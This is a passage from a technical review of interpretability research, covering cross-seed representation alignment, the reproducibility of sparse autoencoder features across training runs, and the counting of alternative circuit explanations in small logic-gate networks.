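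At seven sites in the stream, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third layer's output onwards. McCann then used Procrustes to fit a rotation for each pair of copies at each site and applied the SAE to the rotated activations. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Explained variance is a poor test of whether the copies share the SAE's features. In a smaller experiment with a two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences, McCann also gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The explained variance was between 0.94 and 0.98, although such vectors contain no features. Rotated activations from other seeds scored 0.976 to 0.990. An SAE with many more latents than dimensions can apparently reconstruct almost anything that varies along the same directions as the real activations.

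Firing patterns are a better test. McCann correlated each latent's activations on the first copy with its activations on another copy given the same text. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. After rotation, 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the site. Rotation recovers part of the agreement, but a typical latent still responds quite differently in another run. This can happen even when reconstruction is good, because different combinations of latents can produce nearly the same activation vector.

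After aligning the weights of two seeds of the bracket model, McCann also replaced each of ten components with its average output and measured the increase in loss. The increases in one seed correlated with those in the other at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the two shared their input and output weights. Their activation spaces agreed closely up to a rotation, but the computation was distributed differently across their heads and MLPs.

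McCann also proposes rotating steering vectors before moving them to another model, but the experiments on Pythia didn't test this. They moved three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, without rotating them. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from, which shows that unrotated vectors don't transfer cleanly.

### Whether a random-looking rotation is a discovery

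McCann's most striking claim is that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. Part of the evidence is their distance from the identity matrix I, which averaged 31.99, while random rotations in 512 dimensions give about √1024 = 32. For any rotation R of d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The distance is therefore close to 32 whenever that sum is small. A plain reordering that moves every coordinate has a diagonal of zeros, so its distance is exactly 32.

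McCann also found that the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations, which lie on a circle, have nearly uniform angles, and Theus and colleagues found the same for the rotations from their weight matching. But a reordering that moves all 512 coordinates in one cycle also has evenly spaced angles, so neither test can distinguish a random rotation from the case that matters most here, in which every run uses the same special coordinates in a different order.

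A third test does give evidence against a fully shared set of coordinates. McCann looked for the reordering of the coordinates closest to each fitted rotation and found that it was still 29.6 away, about the distance expected for a random rotation. If the runs shared all their coordinates up to order and sign, with half of the signs reversed, the distance would be about 22.6. The test wouldn't easily reveal a few shared coordinates, since five among 512 would change the distance by only about half a percent.

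Random initialization alone should make the rotation between two models look random, unless the optimizer favours particular axes. Training adds the agreement that remains after the rotation, and the firing correlations suggest that this agreement is partial.

Adam could favour some coordinates in every run, but the fitted rotations show no sign of this on a large scale. This is compatible with the experiments in which Adam trained more slowly in rotated coordinates, because an optimizer can work better along certain axes without assigning the same concept to the same axis in every run. The Procrustes fit also determines R poorly along directions with little variance, so R may look random there whatever the networks have learned.

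One of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When SAEs trained on different copies were compared without rotating either dictionary, each dictionary vector's best match in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. For unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best of 4,096 candidates would typically reach only about 0.16. McCann explains that the dictionaries align while the encoders read from rotated frames. But an SAE's dictionary has to rebuild the same activations that its encoder reads, so both belong to the same frame. The SAEs may instead have started from the same random vectors and changed little in training, in which case the match comes from their initialization and not from the language models.

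### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models have different architectures or some learn from images and others from text. To test this Platonic Representation Hypothesis, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether pictures with similar representations had captions with similar representations.

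*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. It identified two ways larger models can look more similar without being so.

Width can raise linear CKA even between unrelated representations. For two independent sets of n Gaussian vectors with d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 when n is 1,024 and d is 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The baseline for overlap between k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 when k is 10 and n is 1,024.

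Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,024 for two 32-layer models.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. If τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, a raw score s becomes

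s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.8, for instance, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

This correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart the inputs are, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

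The critique leaves in place the main evidence for the original hypothesis of convergence, which was always neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had reported only a very weak trend with CKA. The warning about width also applies to retraining experiments, since a high CKA between two copies of a wide model trained from different seeds means little if it is measured on few inputs.

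### What the models agree on

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a sparse list of attributes for each object but represent those attributes with different vectors. They tested this with 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and combined image-text models. For each, they trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on activations from captioned photographs, then compared neighbour overlap between models for the SAE codes and the original activations. Overlap was usually higher for the codes, especially between images and text, but it was lower for some pairs of similar models. Since neighbour overlap compares inputs and not latents, this doesn't show that individual latents match.

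In a second experiment, Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models arrange common English words. The models' arrangements matched best for the most frequent words, and disagreement grew roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Sampling error follows the same pattern, so they attribute the disagreement on rare words to noise from limited training data. If that is right, similarity measured on ordinary text overstates how similarly two models represent rare concepts.

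They also dispute the explanation of the width effect. They argue that calculations with independent random numbers may not carry over to real representations, and that wider models may agree more because they can store attributes along more nearly perpendicular directions. This objection applies more to the theory behind the correction than to its results, because Gröger and colleagues built their baseline by shuffling real activations, which doesn't assume independent coordinates.

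You and colleagues object to the contrast between local and global agreement because the two scores differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap compares which inputs are related, whereas CKA compares numerical similarities. To separate these differences, they built a global score that also ignores distances. They link all the inputs of each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects every point, and count the links that the two trees share.

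This score was above chance for all 204 combinations, generally rose with model size, and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You and colleagues conclude that agreement on relations extends to the global scale, but the high correlation is weak evidence about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links, so the tree largely measures local structure.

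Their results on distances are more informative. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical distances, and t sets the tolerance. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1 and 0.39 for t = 0.1. At t = 0.1, the corrected scores kept 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At t = 0.01, they kept about 6% each. A stricter tolerance lowers any score, but the trend with model size also flattened. Agreement about distances is thus weak between vision and language models at both scales.

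These studies compare models with different architectures and training data, so they don't measure how well two seeds agree. Nelson and colleagues' pair of Pythia-160M models comes closer to a comparison of seeds. For that pair, the best rigid map improved on reordering but still left a substantial error. Linear identifiability may explain some of the agreement between such models, at least in the final layer.

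### Why a shared space doesn't pick out a direction

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change the distances or inner products between inputs, so it doesn't change CKA, neighbour overlap or tree overlap either. Even a perfect score is therefore compatible with any choice of axes. For example, if one run has perpendicular directions for "cat" and "car", we can't use these scores to justify preferring those directions to "cat + car" and "cat − car".

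A fitted map between two models doesn't single out which directions are the model's components, because it assigns a counterpart to every direction. If a researcher finds a direction for gender in one run, maps it to a second run, and confirms that it separates male from female words there, this shows that the second run also encodes gender linearly. But if the map is accurate, a mixture of gender and royalty will transfer just as well and separate the same words in both runs.

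A better test of the map is to find the gender direction separately in the second run and compare it with the mapped one. A match still wouldn't show that gender is a natural unit of the network, because the researcher chose the direction by labelling words as male or female. Labels for any other linearly encoded property, including the mixture, would also produce matching directions. Evidence that training singles out one of these directions has to come from a method that finds it in each run without labels.

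## Repeated feature extraction: whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

An SAE learns directions without labels, so repeated runs can show whether it finds the same ones each time. Some researchers train several SAEs with different seeds on the activations of one fixed language model, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs. Others train SAEs on different language models and look for corresponding latents, where disagreement can come from the SAEs, the models or both. If SAEs trained on one model always agreed, that model's activations would determine the latents, but training the language model again might still lead to different latents.

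### Two SAEs on one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

Paulo and Belrose matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using the dictionary vectors and once using the encoder vectors, which determine the inputs that activate each latent. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents met this condition.

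Matches like this almost never occur by chance. For unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, the best of 32,768 candidates typically reaches a cosine of about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, with an angle of almost 46 degrees between them. In the earlier example of dogs and poodles, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71, so a latent for dogs and a latent for poodles could count as the same feature. In practice, the cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so the exact threshold matters less.

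After Paulo and Belrose added seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, about 35% of a run's latents still had no partner in any other run. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the eight other runs, only about 1% would have had no partner. So some latents recur in almost every run, while others almost never recur. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

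In an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared between training runs. On Pythia-160M, overlap fell when the SAE had more latents or kept more of them active per input, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

Many of the latents without partners were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation separated texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. For example, the explanation of one latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, but the latent's alignment with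 its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same latent.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and kept 64 active, and again only the starting weights differed. For each latent i in one run, they estimated a reappearance probability:

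p_i = (number of other runs with a dictionary vector at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75, with most latents near one end of the scale or the other. A latent counts as stable if p_i is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The paper reports the shares for this setting twice, once as 52% stable and 10% unstable and once as 45% and 8%. As the training text increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

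Unstable latents tend to respond to the surface form of words. One activated on words that start with "wr", whereas a stable latent activated on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, then reconstructed the activations from the rest. An average unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens and an average stable one on 0.44%, so four unstable latents together are active more often than one stable latent. Removing the unstable latents still lowered the explained variance much less, and it did less harm to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstructed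 activations replaced the originals. Stable latents more often have very high activations, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why 42% and 75% are compatible

Both figures estimate how many of one run's latents have a match in one other run, so they measure nearly the same quantity. But the studies used different language models, sites within those models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

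Allowing several latents to share a partner made almost no difference in either study. The condition on encoder vectors could matter more, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only dictionary vectors. Two latents can add the same vector to the reconstruction but activate on different inputs. When Nelson and colleagues compared TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries matched across runs much better than the sets of active latents did.

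Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M, this time on its residual stream. At layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable, which implies an average reappearance probability of at least 0.56. So dictionary size and the choice of language model can't explain the whole gap. The other possible causes are the site in the model, the number of active latents, the training data and the condition on encoder vectors, and no experiment has separated their effects.

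The effect of dictionary size also depends on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share at layer 7 fell from 8% to 5% in GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, the unstable share stayed below 5% at all three layers they tested. These results don't support a general rule that SAEs diverge with increasing scale, a pattern Paulo and Belrose suggested.

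### Different axes in the same subspace

A latent may fail to reappear because the second SAE does not represent the latent's part of the activation space, or because it represents that part with different vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation. They measured the effective rank of each group of dictionary vectors, which is n for n perpendicular vectors of equal length and lower when the vectors are concentrated in fewer dimensions. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their dictionary vectors in one run worked almost as well on another run.

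They reproduced the effect with synthetic activations in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had directions spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The combined contribution of those 20 features to an activation always lies in the plane and has just two coordinates, so many different sets of vectors in the plane can reconstruct it.

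GPT-2's unstable latents are much less crowded than the features in the synthetic plane, which has ten per dimension. A GPT-2 SAE has roughly 1,600 unstable latents with an effective rank between 450 and 500, or only three or four per dimension. A subspace that large would also overlap considerably with almost any other. The explanation could still be right if the unstable latents form many small, crowded groups, but measuring them all together can't reveal such groups. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a possible mechanism, not that it produces every unstable latent.

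Such groups might represent smooth shapes like those described in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week form a ring, and those for temperatures, colours and years also form smooth shapes. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that together span it and are active everywhere on it. It can also divide the shape into stretches, with different latents for each. The stretches can begin anywhere, so two runs may divide the same shape differently and reconstruct it equally well.

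If one run covers a circle with three latents 120 degrees apart and a second run uses three latents turned by 60 degrees, each latent's best match has a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as shared. With seven evenly spaced latents in each run, each latent's best match would have a cosine of at least 0.90 at any rotation, so all seven would count as shared. Four evenly spaced latents in the plane would give every direction in it a match above 0.7. The reappearance probability of 0.25 in the synthetic experiment therefore suggests that the learned latents were few, bunched together or tilted out of the plane.

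Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. All five needed far more latents to rebuild a shape than the number of dimensions it occupies, and the latents overlapped irregularly. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAE features vary between runs because latents can divide up a shape in many ways, but they base this on geometry rather than a comparison of seeds.

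They also developed a method that could allow such a comparison. It groups latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. These groups matched known concepts such as colours and temperature, whereas groups based on the cosine between dictionary vectors did not. Researchers could group the latents from each run separately and test whether the groups recur even where single latents don't.

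### Latents that split and merge as the dictionary grows

Even when training runs with different random seeds find the same latents, those latents depend on how many the researcher allows. In one example of feature splitting, a single latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) became three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

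In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2. A latent from the larger SAE carries new information if adding it to the smaller SAE improves reconstruction, whereas worse reconstruction means that the smaller SAE already represented the information, which is now included twice. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 with the nearest latent in the smaller SAE separated the two cases fairly well.

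Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own latent and activate only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. For the same reason, a single poodle latent replaced "dog" plus "poodle" in the earlier example.

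To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each vector. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

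This is good evidence that the claim "the model has an Einstein feature" depends on the size of the SAE. It is weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental, since the meta-SAE's size of 2,304 is also arbitrary and it left about 45% of the variance unexplained. Leask and colleagues also compared two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart at a cosine above 0.7. Their SAEs used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, the type that Paulo and Belrose also found to be more consistent. SAEs trained from different seeds can therefore have closely matching latents that an SAE of a different size would replace with others.

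### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality. Labelling thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and the labels are of little use for another SAE with different latents. Methods that steer a model or remove a bias by changing single latents also assume that those latents are well defined. Song and colleagues answer the objection that SAEs only need to give a useful decomposition by arguing that a useful decomposition is worth more if it is stable.

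Song and colleagues measure consistency by pairing the dictionary vectors from separate training runs with Hungarian matching, then averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored 0.82, while SAEs with a ReLU and sparsity penalty scored 0.47. On Gemma-2 2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57, respectively. They conclude that high consistency is attainable with the right architecture.

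These scores are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the setting that gave the highest agreement for that type of SAE. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was the sparsest setting tried, with 20 active latents. A score of 0.82 is an average over pairs of latents, so it doesn't mean that 82% of latents recur exactly. The average would be the same if 80% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.18. The score also covers only the dictionary, so it doesn't measure whether the same latents are active on the same text.

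Common features were much more consistent than rare ones. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times. Latents with similar vectors also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how closely the explanations of matched latents agreed. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

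Song and colleagues' ranking of SAE types is the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found, and of what Gerasimov and colleagues found later. The most likely reason is dead latents, which are almost never active. A dead latent receives little or no training signal, so its vector stays close to its random starting point and doesn't resemble any vector from the other run. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more dead latents than their TopK SAEs, and their average includes all of these latents. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives inactive latents. ReLU SAEs may therefore be inconsistent only in the latents they rarely or never use.

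Song and colleagues also tested how well agreement between runs reflects recovery of the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, each SAE's best matches to the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two SAEs was only 0.77. An SAE can therefore contain nearly all the true features along with surplus latents that differ from run to run. Low average agreement shows that the dictionary as a whole isn't identifiable, but some of its latents may still be correct.

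### Ways to make latents more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs keep a latent's activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. HierarchicalTopK SAEs learn to reconstruct each model activation at several values of k, the number of latents used, at once.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
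|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents but reconstructs the activations least accurately. JumpReLU has a better tradeoff. It matches TopK's reconstruction accuracy and has a third as many unstable latents, but it is less sparse, with 93 active latents compared with TopK's 80.

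Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 and tested on vision models, tie the dictionary vectors to typical examples in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction, so there is no evidence here of a gain for language models. Another 2025 proposal puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few, then the first several, and so on, to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Its proponents report better consistency, but Gerasimov and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

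Results for related designs are mixed. HierarchicalTopK, which also trains one dictionary at several levels of detail, cut the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% and lowered explained variance by 0.016. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did worse than comparable SAEs without nesting in tests by Song and colleagues, scoring 0.63 against 0.77 on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to errors along low-variance directions. This reduced instability but made the reconstruction much less accurate.

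Their most successful remedy was to pool the dictionary vectors from independently trained SAEs, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 vectors with the highest reappearance probability, and briefly train a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Its individual latents were slightly better at detecting known concepts (0.673 against 0.656), and their automatic explanations scored higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing concepts by switching latents off. An SAE built from the least reproducible vectors performed worse than one trained from random weights on the same amount of text.

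The method requires training several SAEs. The starting vectors are stable partly because Gerasimov and colleagues chose them for stability. During the brief training, some latents moved to directions that reappeared less often, so unstable directions may help with reconstruction. A stricter test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

### SAEs on different language models

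*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends the comparison from SAEs trained with different seeds to SAEs trained on different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work by Junxuan Wang and colleagues that identifies corresponding SAE features across different architectures. As with neurons, researchers can match SAE latents between models by correlating their activations on the same text.

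Comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) across models requires the usual baseline for chance matches and a second baseline for how well two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds agree. Suppose SAEs on two different models share 38% of their latents. If two SAEs on the same model share 42%, nearly all the disagreement across models could come from variation between SAE training runs. If they share 94%, most of it must come from differences between the models.

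The SAEs must also start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They warn that this probably contributed to the good matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

McCann's test avoids the problem by using a single SAE on nine copies of Pythia-70m, so differences between SAE seeds can't affect the results. Applying the SAE twice to one copy would give a correlation of exactly 1 for every latent. The much weaker correlations McCann found between copies therefore come entirely from differences between the copies or from the rotation's failure to align them.

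## Exhaustive search in small networks: how many explanations fit the same behaviour

Even if every training run produced the same neurons and latents, researchers could still disagree about how those parts work together. They can test only a few explanations of a language model's behaviour, so finding one that fits doesn't rule out the others. In a tiny network, a computer can test every possible circuit. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 18 connections, so there are only 2^18 = 262,144 ways to choose which connections belong to a circuit.

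In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran exhaustive searches on networks trained to compute logic gates, to find out whether the tests that interpretability researchers use would rule out all but one explanation.

### Two strategies and their tests

A researcher can first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what each unit in the circuit computes, a strategy Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". In the opposite strategy, "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and searches the network for units that carry the algorithm's intermediate values.

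To test a circuit, the experimenters delete the rest of the network and run the circuit alone. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which its output S(x) differs from the full network's output g(x):

error = 1 − (1/n) Σ 1[S(x) = g(x)]

The sum runs over n inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

An interpretation of a circuit gives each unit a logic gate and a rule for reading its activation as 0 or 1. It is a consistent mapping if the value the gate computes from the unit's inputs, each read as 0 or 1, always matches the value the rule reads from the unit's actual activation. For example, if an AND unit receives input from two units that both read as 1, its gate gives 1. If the network computes an activation of 0.9 for that unit and the rule reads 0.9 as 1, the two values match.

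Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For example, XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and one algorithm for it is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Suppose a researcher believes that neuron 5 carries the value of "A or B". The researcher runs the network on a source input, (0, 1), and records neuron 5's activation, then runs the network on a base input, (0, 0), while setting neuron 5 to the recorded activation. In the algorithm, changing "A or B" from 0 to 1 while "A and B" stays at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. The network passes if its output also changes to 1. IIA is the share of all pairs of base and source inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs.

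### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units until it computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits in it that also computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They then started from candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that implemented them. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Together the two had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

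For another XOR network of the same size, they listed all 56 formulas that compute XOR with at most three levels of AND, OR and NOT. Four fitted perfectly. That network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations.

These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. In the second network, one of the four formulas is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". The two are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, and their mappings use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are a similar pair that compute XOR in the same way and then combine the result with "A or B" again, which is redundant. All four therefore use the same method to compute XOR. The real ambiguity is where the network computes "A or B", since either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can stand for it.

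A similar check is possible for one of that network's circuits, because Méloux and colleagues list all 24 of its interpretations. They use only six ways of reading the neurons' activations as 0 or 1. The four interpretations that share a reading give every neuron the same value on every input and differ only in the gates they assign to neurons. For example, the output neuron could compute "not P" or "Q and not P", where P and Q are the two neurons that feed it. These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on any of the four inputs. An experimenter could set both to 0 and see which gate is right, but the consistency test doesn't require this.

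The six readings exist because the neurons aren't binary. One neuron in the first hidden layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a middle value when one of them is, and its highest when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is between the low and middle values, and "neither" if it is between the middle and high values. Describing the neuron as counting the ones among its inputs would cover both readings, but the search allowed only logic gates, so some of the ambiguity comes from forcing a graded quantity into two values. Researchers who label a language model's neuron as on or off for a concept face the same choice of threshold.

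### What raises and lowers the count

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with many random seeds and with changes to the network's size, task and training.

| Change | Interpretations, circuit first | Mappings, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 units | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
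| Four gates learned at once instead of one | Fell | Fell |
| Training continued to a loss of 10⁻⁵ or less | No significant change | Slightly fewer algorithms fitted |

In the experiment on size, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that included more than 70% of the network. Learning more than four gates at once made no further significant difference. Some untrained networks that computed a gate by chance also had several explanations, so training isn't the cause of the ambiguity.

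Many perfect circuits may be padded versions of others, since a perfect circuit stays perfect when a unit that contributes nothing is added. Ten such units would turn one circuit into 1,024. Preferring the simplest explanation would exclude the padded versions, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different account. They also discuss, but don't test, stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states or requiring evidence that the excluded components have no effect on the behaviour. They leave open whether explanations need to be unique at all.

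### Whether the result carries over to language models

The main objection is that a network with six hidden units and four possible inputs is very different from a language model. Four inputs rule out very few hypotheses, whereas a language model's circuit has to work on many different sentences. Méloux and colleagues reply that if the problem disappears in larger models, someone has to show why.

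They also tried a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. Searching only the small final part, they found 3,209 perfect circuits. Adding the whole earlier part to any of these gives a perfect circuit for the full network, which therefore has at least 3,209. This shows that realistic inputs don't remove the ambiguity, but it is little evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was as small as before.

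*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when equivalent circuits arise, again in small networks trained on logical functions. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so making a network sparser does not reliably make its circuit unique. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, but their circuits were increasingly redundant.

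These findings point in opposite directions for language models. The models are very wide, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also use the same units for a great many tasks, which reduced the number in the experiments with several gates. Neither study tested a transformer, so the net effect is unknown. In transformers too, a perfect score on circuit error or IIA doesn't show that an explanation is unique, so a researcher who finds one good circuit in GPT-2 may have missed others.

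### When the map may be arbitrarily complex

Méloux and colleagues assigned algorithmic variables to neurons or groups of neurons. In language models, researchers usually search for directions instead, using a method called distributed alignment search. An invertible alignment map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of them to a variable of the algorithm. To intervene, the researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input and maps the result back to activations. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's.

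Sutter and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm, given some assumptions. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs have different activations at every layer, and that each possible output can be reached from some activation at each layer. They also assume that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and that it solves the task.

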